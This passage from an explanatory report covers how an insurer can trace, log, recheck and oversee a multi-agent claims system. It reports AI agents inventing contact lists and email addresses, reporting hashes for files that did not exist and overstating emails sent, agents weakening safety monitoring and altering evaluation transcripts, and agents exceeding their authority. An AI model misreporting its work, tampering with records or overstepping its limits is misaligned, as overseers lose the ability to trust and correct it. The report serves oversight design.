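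A companion W3C standard, Baggage, carries extra labels along the same route. Kube Agentic Networking, a group that works on running agents with the Kubernetes software, proposes using it to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority. An insurer could also add the claim number, but should leave out the claimant's name because every service along the route can read the labels. Those services can also change the labels, so the payment system should never accept one as proof of authority.

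PROV, which W3C published in 2013, is a vocabulary for describing where things came from. It distinguishes entities, such as an invoice, from activities, such as reading the invoice, and from agents, which can be people, organisations or software. It can record the link that Trace Context misses, namely that the intake agent's activity generated the account entry, the entry derived from the invoice, and the payment used the entry. It can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another and that an activity followed a plan, such as version 6 of the payment rule. PROV does not pass identifiers between running systems or determine which events to log, and it has no standard field for a spending limit.

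OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for collecting traces and measurements from software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give standard names to the fields for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the type of operation and the model. They have separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that produced the response, so an insurer that records both can see when a provider has switched models partway through a job. Recording the text of messages and instructions is optional. The conventions list no fields for the authority behind an action or the business rule applied, so the insurer has to add its own.

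OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", and they change often. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in each release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the old name would miss newer records. The conventions have since moved to their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Generative AI semantic conventions*), and TrueFoundry, a vendor of software for running AI models, describes them as still in development there. An insurer that expects to search its records in three years should store the version of the conventions with each record and use its own fixed names for the eleven entries.

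Engineers who use traces for debugging often keep only a sample by default to save money. If the insurer kept 10% of its traces, it would have a one-in-ten chance of having the one for the roofer's payment. Sampling is reasonable for measuring speed, but the insurer needs a record of every payment.

### The gap in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which makes it an obvious place to record tool calls. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (published by the privacy association IAPP on 30 September 2026), Duraphe welcomes the protocol's new central access controls but reports that the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. An organisation may control which systems its agents can reach but discover during an incident that it cannot tell what an agent did there.

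The latest release of the Model Context Protocol, published on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), specifies the names and formats to use when software passes on a trace in a tool call. The convention does not require software to pass on traces, and it defines no audit record. By default, the agent's side and the tool's side produce separate traces, according to the documentation of the tracing tool Langfuse.

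The July release also marked the protocol's own logging feature for removal, though the feature will keep working for at least twelve months. The project directs developers of remote tools to OpenTelemetry instead. The release removed sessions too, so the protocol no longer gives a tool server a session number to group one agent's calls. An insurer that used session numbers to match calls to claims now has to send its own claim number.

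No later release has closed the gap, and the Model Context Protocol project plans its next one for 30 March 2027. Early in 2026, the project's roadmap listed audit trails among the problems that companies predictably run into, but the maintainers called this area the least defined of their four priorities. The roadmap that followed the July release prioritizes agent identity and delegation to sub-agents and does not mention audit trails. A project list of accepted proposals, with entries up to October 2026, contains none about audit logs. The project can publish optional extensions between releases, so some help with audit trails could arrive before March.

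In the meantime, the insurer can send its agents' remote tool calls through a gateway it controls. Under the July release, each of these calls must name the tool in a header, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project requires servers to reject a call if the header and the contents don't match. The gateway can therefore log which tool an agent called without reading a claimant's documents. It will miss calls to tools that run on the same machine as the agent, so those need their own logging.

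### Why messages are not enough

Someone who read only the messages in the orchestration would find no mistake in the payment to the roofer. The orchestrator told the payment agent to pay the verified account, and the payment agent got the wrong account number from the claim file.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the AI Village, where an empty file misled four agents for four days about the invented 93-person contact list. AI Digest, the Village's organiser, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that the agent Sonnet had named the file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", which made it look like a genuine export.

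The messages were also misleading. According to the AI Digest timeline, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that did not exist. Software computes a hash from a file's contents, so a genuine one would have been good evidence that the file existed. The agents also saved the false information in their memories. An organiser eventually told them that one of them had probably made up the sign-ups they were looking for, and that all of them had then recorded the made-up sign-ups.

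A log of changes to shared files could have ended the search quickly. It would have shown that Sonnet created the file only because of a message from o3, and that the file was empty.

Each memory entry should also keep a link to the record it came from, because agents repeatedly summarise memory. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its action log. After enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as given.

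For each change to a shared file or memory, the insurer should record the old and new values, the agent instance that made the change, the time, the claim number and the source of the new value. The source might be a document, a person, a calculation or another agent's statement, or the value might have no source. The payment system can then use this information in its check, for instance by rejecting any account number that did not come from the claimant's verified details.

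Memory can also connect otherwise unrelated claims. If the fraud agent relies on a flag from a March claim when it assesses one in June, the June record should include the March claim's number. Otherwise, the insurer could correct the March flag and never find the June decision that depended on it.

Messages may also become less useful as evidence over time. The failures Reid and colleagues examine include communication between agents drifting until people can no longer understand it. If that happened, investigators would have to rely mainly on changes to files and effects on the outside world.

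### Recording effects where they happen

Over two weeks, Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. An agent counting its attempts could have reported about 300 emails sent, while the mail servers' delivery records would have shown a small fraction of that.

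The record of an effect outside the AI system should come from the system where the effect occurred. Suppose an insurer's agent pays a roofer but reports that it reimbursed the claimant. The payment tool's log shows that it sent $4,800 to the roofer's account, 7731, and the bank confirms that the account received the money. The bank's confirmation is the best evidence of where the money went, though it doesn't show which rule allowed the payment. The insurer should also keep the agent's false report, clearly labelled, because other agents may have relied on it.

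The records also need to be stored where agents cannot alter them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened some of its safety monitoring. In one investigation, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The logging software should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the agents should have no access to its settings. A team other than the one that runs the agents should control the storage. The software can also include in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If anyone later changes an entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

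A chain of hashes reveals changes to the records but not events that nobody recorded. Staff can find those by comparing the records with an outside source. For example, if the bank made 310 payments in a week and the insurer has records of only 308, someone has to explain the other two.

### From a trace to accountability evidence

A complete and unaltered trace may still be of little use to a claimant who was never paid. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a trace is accountability evidence only if it also leads to a procedure that lets someone question the action and change its consequences.

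To see how much of this is publicly visible, they audited 63 published sources about systems that act for users. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other items, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder recorded how clearly each source described a range of functions.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
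|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits of authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery or reversal | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Most sources mentioned some form of human review or error handling but left out the details needed to judge it. A source that mentioned a "human in the loop" counted as a partial description unless it specified when the person would step in and for which actions. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a retry does not undo actions already taken, such as sending an email. The one clear description of how to contest an action came from general work on contestable AI and did not concern a running agent system.

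The pattern was similar in research papers and other sources. Shi and DiFranzo also searched the texts for related terms and found an average hit rate of 0.49 for words about tools and traces, compared with 0.11 for words about checks, reversal and appeals.

The audit is limited because the researchers deliberately chose sources with plenty of technical detail, and no second coder checked the results. There is also little reason for a paper about tool use to describe a complaints process. The figures show what outsiders can learn from public sources, and many companies may have controls they do not publish. Still, a deployer that chooses a product from its public documentation will probably learn much more about what the agent can do than about how to undo its actions.

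In the roofer's case, the entries for authority and rule connect the payment to the head of home claims. The claimant also needs a reference number for the payment and a way to have someone correct it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend producing different views of the same record. Developers might see every step, and auditors the permissions and versions. The claimant would see only the action that affected them, the basis for it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected.

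### How much to log

The reason to log everything is that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. The fraud loop began when the intake agent marked vague answers as "unclear", a detail that would have seemed too trivial to keep. If the insurer had recorded only final decisions, it might have noticed the wrong refusals without being able to explain them.

Storing records usually costs less than having staff read them. If the orchestration takes 60 steps per claim, 400 claims a week produce 24,000 entries. At 100 kilobytes of text each, they take up 2.4 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. But a person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need about 67 hours to read a week's entries. The insurer therefore needs structured entries that staff can search and count, with the full text available when they need it.

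Full text also contains far more personal information than most disputes require. Shi and DiFranzo found that only nine of the 63 sources in the audit clearly addressed privacy or surveillance. They argue that the people who will have to judge an action, rather than the system's storage capacity, should determine how much evidence is enough.

Recording human decisions also means recording employees. Chappidi and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and DiFranzo summarise, show that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, intensify surveillance and meet resistance. For example, an insurer might learn from timestamps that its claims handlers approve payments after four seconds, which it needs to know. But if managers used the same timestamps to rank handlers by speed, they would encourage four-second approvals. The insurer should agree with its staff in advance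 on who can see this information and for what purpose.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the eleven entries for every consequential step and store the full text separately for a shorter time. Staff would open the text only for a dispute or an investigation. If a complaint or a suspicious pattern appeared, the insurer would preserve the text of the affected claims. A pattern may still emerge after the insurer has deleted the text, so the entry for inputs should include small judgements that later steps use, such as the "unclear" marks.

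Separate storage also lets the insurer delete personal data without breaking the chain of hashes. The unalterable record can contain a reference to a document and a hash of it, while the document itself is stored where the insurer can delete it. An ordinary hash offers little protection for something as short as an account number, because a computer can try every possible number until one matches. The software should therefore compute the hash with a secret key. Even then, the remaining entries may count as personal data for as long as the claim number can lead back to the claimant, so the insurer has to set a date for deleting them too.

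## Deciding what to recheck after the system changes

When an insurer's records show that its claims system has changed, someone has to decide whether to just log the change, test the system for two weeks or reassess the risks. Running every test after every change would leave little time for anything else. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much checking it needs, since one added instruction about the length of replies made Claude Code measurably worse in spring 2026.

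### Sorting changes by their effect on the work

The written description of the work is a better guide. Before a change goes live, the person proposing it can answer two questions:

1. Does it alter the purpose of the work, its permitted or forbidden effects, the people affected, how easily the insurer can reverse those effects, or the owner?
2. Could it alter any decision, what the agents can reach, what the system records, or how staff stop it?

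| Answers | What has changed | Example | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No to both | Neither the work nor the way the system does it | Moving the logs to a larger disk | A log entry and an automatic check that the system still runs |
| Yes to the second only | How the system does the work | Replacing the model | A new configuration snapshot, tests of the whole system and a staged release |
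| Yes to the first | The work | Raising the payment limit to $8,000 | A new risk assessment, a check of the legal duties and the owner's approval, then the same tests |

Anyone who is unsure should answer yes. The head of home claims should also see a sample of the answers, because an engineer with a deadline has a reason to prefer the log entry.

Replacing a model changes how the system does the work, even if the provider describes the new version as an improvement. The provider can also switch models without the insurer noticing if the software requests the model by an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a different version. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) measured how often agents declined to respond to users' challenges in online forums. In one forum, a Claude agent declined 32% of the time under the default alias "opus", but only 7–11% of the time when the researchers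 specified version 4.7. To get reproducible results, the researchers had to hold the alias, the scaffolding and the system prompt constant as well as the model version.

How a new tool should be classified depends on what it can do. A tool that looks up past weather changes how the system assesses a storm claim, while one that emails repairers lets the system do something new that affects another group of people. A new supplier usually changes the work itself, because another company will now hold claimants' data. If an existing supplier updates its fraud rules, that changes only how the system does the work.

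Reid and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so even a tidier version of the same prompt needs testing. An edit that adds a new reason to refuse claims also changes the task itself. Changing a setting can have the same effect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting applicants. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has touched its code or training data.

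Changes caused by accumulated memory are harder to catch because nobody proposes them, so the insurer needs scheduled checks. Once a week, it could run the same test claims with the agents' current memory and again with the memory emptied to see how much the memory affects decisions. If staff find an entry that works as a rule, such as "claims from this postcode are usually inflated", they should remove it or take it to the owner as a change to the work.

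For sub-agents the system creates mid-job, the insurer has to rely on limits set in advance, including on their tools and data. A sub-agent within those limits needs only a log entry, and the harness should refuse to create one that exceeds them. If an engineer wants to raise the limits, that request should be sorted like any other change.

### What a configuration snapshot contains

CERRE's paper groups technical and organisational changes into four layers, which also make a useful checklist for a snapshot.

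| Layer | What the insurer saves |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, its settings and any additional training |
| Surrounding system | Prompts, harness and scaffold versions, the tool catalogue with its permissions, connections between agents, limits on sub-agents, and the state of memory |
| Safeguards | Filters, payment limits, alert thresholds and the version of each business rule |
| People and companies | Who approves what, who can stop the system, and which suppliers and reported versions are in use |

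The last layer is easy to forget. If a manager doubles the number of claims each handler has to approve in a day, more wrong decisions may get through even though the software hasn't changed.

The insurer should take a snapshot before and after every planned change, and when a supplier announces a change. Memory changes by itself, so it needs a snapshot at fixed intervals, perhaps every night. After an incident, staff should take a snapshot before anyone repairs anything. Each snapshot needs fresh copies of only the parts that have changed. A claim still open during an update needs pointers to both snapshots and a note of which steps ran under each version.

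Saving agents' memory conflicts with privacy. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority wants organisations to separate this memory by user and purpose, keep it for strictly limited periods and be able to erase personal data from it. A snapshot should therefore refer to memory entries stored elsewhere instead of copying them. Once the insurer erases an entry, it can no longer reproduce the saved state exactly, and it should note this in the snapshot.

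The insurer can't take a snapshot of a supplier's internal system, and the supplier may change that system without changing its version number. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's accuracy and response style had changed while its version name stayed the same. As a partial substitute for a snapshot, the insurer can send the same few dozen test documents to each outside service every day and keep the answers.

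### Telling drift from ordinary variation

A system can decide the same claim differently on two runs, because language models normally generate text partly at random. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived agents, includes three reruns of several set-ups. One set-up scored 23.9%, 20.1% and 25.6% with nothing changed between runs. If an update had come between the last two, engineers might have credited it with a 5.5-point improvement.

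*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes how to avoid mistaking an agent's ordinary variation for drift. Researchers first run the original agent again in a fresh session and measure how much its behaviour varies. Then they replace the model and repeat the tests. A difference counts as drift only if it is larger than the variation between runs of the original agent.

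This requires a snapshot, because the insurer can't rerun an agent unless it saved the agent's prompts, tools and memory. Without one, if refusals rose between March and June, the insurer couldn't tell whether the cause was a new prompt, three months of memory or chance. A snapshot does not keep a retired model available, so the insurer should rerun the agent as soon as it learns the model's retirement date.

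This method works poorly with small tests, because their scores vary so much from run to run that almost any new model will score within the normal range. A pass is informative only if the test was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

Some faults are much more consistent from run to run than overall scores. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents exceeded their authority by running them through multi-step tasks four times each. When an agent exceeded its authority on a task at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of that task's runs on average. Rerunning a suspicious claim several times is therefore an easy way to find out whether a fault is likely to recur. But because such faults are so consistent, running one claim ten times is a poor substitute for checking ten different claims.

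### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposed the Agent Stability Index, a single score for drift in multi-agent systems. The index combines twelve measures of how far a system has moved from its behaviour in its first 20 interactions.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of the reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
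| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents use, in what order and with what values |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree; messages needed per handoff; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new types of error; how often people have to intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results. It uses a moving window of 50 interactions and signals drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

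Rath applied it to 847 simulated workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks successfully, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed about three times as many human interventions. Without countermeasures, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions. It fell only to 0.89 in systems that condensed old history, routed work away from drifting agents and showed agents examples of their early behaviour.

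Rath simulated all of these systems, so the results depend on the simulation's assumptions and can't establish how often real systems drift. Readers can easily miss that the systems were simulated, because the paper's limitations section refers to financial services data and observation windows of up to 18 months. Nannini and colleagues call the study empirical and cite it as showing that such degradation can be measured. The simulation imitated models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. No test of the index on a working system appears to have been published since January 2026.

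The formula can also hide a serious problem. A system that scored 0.9 in the first three groups and 0.2 for behavioural boundaries would total 0.76, which is too high to trigger the alarm even though staff might be correcting it constantly. The index also mostly measures whether behaviour has stayed the same, so a system that had wrongly refused valid claims from the beginning could score well, then score worse after an engineer fixed it. An insurer would learn more from tracking a few of the measures separately, especially human interventions and messages per handoff.

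### When a change is a "substantial modification"

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as the one that ranks the insurer's job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This assessment is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider must first complete it before release. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

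Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Anticipated adaptation.** The ranking agent chooses among documented tools, looks up documents or learns from earlier messages in a session. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Continued learning.** The system keeps training on recruiters' decisions, which changes the model itself. This may be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it.
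- **Emergent drift.** The agent starts combining tools in ways nobody expected, or its accumulated memory gradually changes how it ranks people. Nobody planned the change, and perhaps nobody noticed it.

They consider emergent drift the hardest case. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, treats a modification as an event, such as a software update. But an agent whose memory changes its behaviour a little every day has no obvious moment at which it becomes a different product.

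This difficulty is why they conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently meet the Act's requirements. If providers can't tell whether a system still behaves as it did when they assessed it, they can't show that it is accurate, robust and under effective human oversight. The argument doesn't depend on drift counting as a substantial modification, because providers have to meet these requirements in any case.

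However, the word "currently" is wrong. Nannini and colleagues say that the requirements are already binding, but the rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, so the conclusion is a forecast about the law. It is also narrower than it sounds, because a provider can prevent much of the drift by fixing the model version, restricting tools and clearing memory between jobs.

How much tracing is enough remains in dispute. Nannini and colleagues want a record of the oversight applied to every proposed action. The Act requires oversight that is appropriate and proportionate, so a provider could argue that sampling and automatic alerts are sufficient for low-stakes steps.

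CERRE's paper reads the law more permissively, although it does not respond directly to Nannini and colleagues. It recommends generally keeping routine updates outside the definition of substantial modification, because a broad definition could discourage companies from improving their systems. CERRE's members, which include Apple and Microsoft, contributed support or comments to the series, and Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the conclusions. The paper accepts that many small updates could add up, and suggests that regulators consider periodic reassessments of their combined effect. Such reassessments would help with a series of known updates but do little about drift that nobody can trace.

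Schnurr asks for guidance on agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, but does not propose a rule. Jenkins and colleagues describe a workshop where experts also left open who should monitor drift after release and what evidence should justify recertification. A cautious provider would use the first assessment to define the permitted range of behaviour, including planned model changes, and would then keep enough evidence to show that the system has stayed within it.

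### Testing the whole system

A team that has changed one agent has reason to test the whole system, not only that agent, because small error rates add up. If five agents each do their part of a claim correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake makes the decision wrong, the system gets only about 95% of claims right, assuming the mistakes are independent.

Improving one part of a system can harm another. CERRE's paper gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a ward monitor uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The first vendor then recalibrates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk scores no longer mean what they did when the ward monitor's vendor tested with them. As a result, the monitor may miss patients who are getting worse, even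 though nobody has changed it and each system could still pass its own test.

The insurer can avoid this blind spot by running complete claims through all the agents and checking the final decision, the payment and the steps in between. Koch and Wellbrock include replay, fault injection and "trace contracts" among the ways to check whether controls worked. A trace contract is a rule that the recorded steps must satisfy, such as "no payment without a completed fraud check".

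**Replay** means running the new version on a fixed set of old claims for which experienced handlers have established the right decision. The test software supplies the original documents and recorded replies from outside services, and blocks real payments. If the new version makes a request the old one never made, there is no recorded reply, so the insurer needs a simulated service or a person to provide one. The set should include ordinary claims in realistic proportions and a separate group of difficult ones, such as the roofer's invoice and the burst pipe that led to two payments. Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that small choices in benchmark design can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so the insurer should report the two groups separately.

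**Fault injection** means breaking something on purpose. Testers might make the fraud service time out, put a malicious instruction in an invoice, or stop the orchestrator while its sub-agents are working. The system passes the test if it fails safely, for instance by sending the claim to a person. A system that treats a missing fraud result as "no fraud found" fails the test, even if it decides every normal claim correctly.

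**Staged release** sends a small share of live claims to the new version before the rest. It catches crashes and gross errors well, but 5% of the insurer's claims is only 20 a week. According to CERRE's paper, regulators might treat such a trial of a high-risk system as deployment of the modified system, which could require a new conformity assessment first.

**Rollback** returns the system to an earlier snapshot. The insurer should practise it, because restoring the old software doesn't undo everything the faulty version did. Payments have already gone out, some claims are half finished, and the old version may read memory that the faulty one wrote. Each memory entry needs the number of the snapshot that produced it, so that staff can remove entries written by the faulty version. If the provider has retired the old model, the fallback has to be a different tested version or manual work.

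### How many claims it takes to notice a problem

Suppose the old version decides 2% of claims wrongly and the insurer wants to know whether the new version's error rate has doubled to 4%. Checking 100 claims isn't enough to tell. At a true error rate of 2%, about 14% of samples that size would contain four or more wrong decisions, and at 4%, about 23% would contain two or fewer.

Statisticians usually fix two risks before choosing a sample size. With a 5% two-sided test, the insurer would raise a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty if nothing had changed. With 80% power, it would detect a real doubling four times out of five. These choices give the figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard approximation for the number of claims to check from each version:

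n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The first bracket reflects the two accepted risks, the second the random variation in each version's results, and the last the size of the rise. Because the formula squares the rise, a small rise takes a great deal of testing to detect.

| Wrong decisions rise from 2% to | Claims to check per version | Weeks if staff check all 400 claims | Weeks if staff check 20 a week |
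|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,820 | 9.6 | 191 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 2.9 | 57 |
| 6% | 375 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 10% | 135 | 0.3 | 7 |

Even if staff rechecked every claim, they would need nearly three weeks to detect a doubling. If engineers change the system every week, each version handles only 400 claims, and a comparison of two versions would detect a doubling less than 40% of the time. If the insurer checked only 20 claims a week, the system would change more than fifty times before it could detect a doubling.

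### Slower releases, more checking, parallel running and pooling

The simplest remedy is to change the system less often. The insurer could collect its edits and release them together every three weeks, with an exception for urgent security fixes. But improvements would be delayed, and if a combined release made decisions worse, engineers would have to work out which edit was responsible. A bad version would also stay in use longer. If its error rate were 4% instead of 2%, it would make about eight extra wrong decisions a week, or 23 before the check was complete. The insurer also can't make its model provider follow the same schedule.

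There are only 400 live claims a week, which limits how much more checking can help, but the insurer can also test the system on old claims, which have no such limit. If a handler needs 15 minutes per claim to establish the right decision, preparing 1,140 old claims for replay takes 285 hours. The insurer can then run every new version on them before release. It has to pay to run the model each time, and replace claims as policies and repair prices change. Engineers may end up tuning the system to the test claims, so the insurer should keep some hidden from them.

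Parallel running can save much more human time. Both versions decide the same live claims, but only the old version's decisions take effect. If each decision is simply to pay or refuse, versions that agree on a claim are either both right or both wrong. Staff therefore need to check only the disagreements to find out which version is better.

For example, the old version might make mistakes on 2% of claims, and the new one might correct half of those but make new mistakes on another 3%. By the standard formula for paired comparisons, detecting the difference would take about 780 claims, or two weeks, and staff would check only the 31 or so on which the versions disagreed. The insurer would pay for both systems during that time. Some disagreements would be due to chance, and staff wouldn't find mistakes that both versions made. The new version also couldn't ask a claimant for another photograph,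 so the trial would miss anything that depends on its own questions.

Pooling means treating several versions as one. Three weekly versions with only minor differences provide 1,200 claims, enough to detect a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4% if it occurs in all three. But if only the middle version has a 4% error rate, the pooled rate is 2.7%, and detecting that rise would take about 8,000 claims on each side of the comparison. The insurer should therefore pool only versions whose changes needed no more than a log entry, and use the snapshots to confirm that nothing else changed.

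None of this protects the insurer well against a long series of small increases in the error rate. Ten releases that each add 0.2 percentage points would double the rate from 2% to 4%. Detecting the first increase would take about 80,000 claims per version, or nearly four years of the insurer's business. The insurer should therefore compare the current version with a fixed older one every few months, using the older version's saved results if that model is no longer available.

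For an insurer that changes its system every week, replay is probably the best routine check, with parallel running for new models and other large changes. The random checks of live claims should continue because they can reveal problems that no old claim contains, even though 20 a week are too few to measure a small rise.

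## Where to place human review and how much of it is possible

An insurer can learn something about the general quality of its system's decisions by checking 20 random claims a week, but these checks come too late to stop a particular bad payment. Staff can also act before or during the work, but not at every step, because the system takes about 24,000 steps a week. Even rechecking the 400 final decisions would take 100 hours at 15 minutes each.

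### Five points at which people can act

| Point | What a person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Decides what the agents may do and builds the limits into their tools | Nobody can foresee every case |
| Joint planning | Works out a plan with the agent before it starts | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Approval before an action | Allows or rejects one specific action | Frequent requests make people careless |
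| Live monitoring | Watches the work and interrupts it | Agents may act faster than people can react |
| Review afterwards | Checks results and corrects mistakes | Some effects are permanent by then |

Software developers have used agents heavily for longer than people in most other professions, so their habits are a useful starting point. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

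The interviewed developers described four forms of oversight work: control in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete; joint planning; live monitoring; and review afterwards. These categories partly reflect the interviewers' questions about what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. Developers talked most about review afterwards and rarely watched agents live. The researchers suspect this was because developers split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. One developer found it easier to stop an agent that went off course and start again with a better prompt than to redirect it.

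Reviewing the code was hard because the developers had not written it themselves. Whenever an agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. Many therefore took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary. In unfamiliar areas they tended to just trust the agent. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but such agreement is weak evidence because models share errors.

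The same five review points exist in claims handling, but the developers' habits may not transfer well. Developers can run automated tests and usually undo a change before customers see it, while an insurer has no automated test for whether a refusal was fair and may never recover a payment. The developers were also heavy users at well-funded companies, working on small tasks. The interviews show that these practices exist but not how common they are. Live monitoring may matter more now that agents can work for days.

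### How much to decide in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that much of the work of oversight should be done before the agent starts. If a person has to approve every action, the agent saves little work, and if a person looks only at overall patterns afterwards, some harm has already happened. The paper's example is an agent that manages a professor's calendar. Each decision to decline a meeting is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the request came late, but over a week most of the declined meetings turn out to be with students, whom the professor has a duty to supervise.

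They propose that the principal write a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For home claims, these could be:

- **Purposes:** pay what the policy covers.
- **Limits of authority:** pay no more than $5,000 per claim without approval.
- **Considerations for unclear cases:** a family's safety matters more than a quick decision.
- **Escalation triggers:** pass the claim to a person if the home may be unsafe, or if refusals in one area suddenly rise.

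After each period of work, the principal compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. People still intervene during the work, but only when triggers they chose beforehand are met.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation could write such documents and hold regular inspections without controlling anything. They also limit their account to a single principal supervising one or more systems, which excludes agents that negotiate with each other, oversight shared by several people, and institutions acting as the principal. An insurer falls outside these limits because it is an institution whose managers share oversight. It can use the four kinds of content, but not the paper's conclusions about who must answer for harm.

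*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that setting rules in advance can protect users less than reviewing each action. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions. One group approved or rejected every action and blocked about 60% of the overreach. In a second group, a model screened the actions first, and the group blocked 54%. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first group, after statistical adjustment.

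The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the overreaching requests arrived, people approved two-thirds of them. Yan recruited some of the third group later, so the assignment was not fully random. The categories were also broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user wanted and a lounge pass they had not requested, so "ask" was a sensible answer. An insurer can write narrower rules that make the decision in advance, such as "never pay an unverified account".

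### Choosing the review point by effect

The insurer can choose a review point for each action by asking how much harm a mistake could do and whether staff could reverse it in time.

| Possible effect of a mistake | Review point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Check a sample afterwards | Paying $200 for a broken window |
| Serious harm that staff can still prevent after the action | Delay the effect so that a person can cancel | Cancelling a roof repair due next week |
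| Serious harm that staff may be unable to reverse in time | Approve beforehand | Paying $9,000, or refusing to repair an unsafe ceiling |
| The same, in a case that is new to the system | A person decides, and agents only gather information | The first landslide claim |

Any action moves down one row when the case is new, because past accuracy is weak evidence of how well the system will handle a kind of case it has never seen. The insurer could count a claim as new if its test set contains fewer than 20 claims of that type, or if the claim is among the first handled after a model change. An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide because it is often inaccurate.

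An action should also move down a row if it affects people who cannot easily object. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the people affected by an agent from whoever delegated the work to it, because those affected may never have agreed to its use. The people affected need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and get a remedy. For example, a neighbour whose ceiling leaks because of a delayed repair upstairs may not know that the insurer's system exists.

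The payment and messaging software should assign each action to a row based on facts such as the amount, the recipient and the type of damage. If the agent assigned the row, the same misunderstanding could cause a bad payment and exempt it from review.

Suppose in a typical week the insurer has 40 payments that take a claim past $5,000, 12 refusals involving possibly unsafe homes, and 4 unfamiliar claims. At 15 minutes each, the payments and refusals take 13 hours to review. The unfamiliar claims take an hour each, and 20 random checks take another five hours. The insurer therefore needs 22 hours of review, instead of the 100 hours it would take to review every claim. This saving depends on the rule correctly identifying what is minor, so the random checks should include claims from the first row.

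### Holding one action while other work continues

If the whole system stops whenever one action needs approval, reviewers will feel pressure to approve quickly. The insurer can avoid this by pausing only that action and the steps that depend on it.

Take the burst pipe again, with $3,000 of damage to flooring and $3,000 to furniture. The system pays for the flooring, but the furniture payment would take the claim to $6,000. The hold could work like this:

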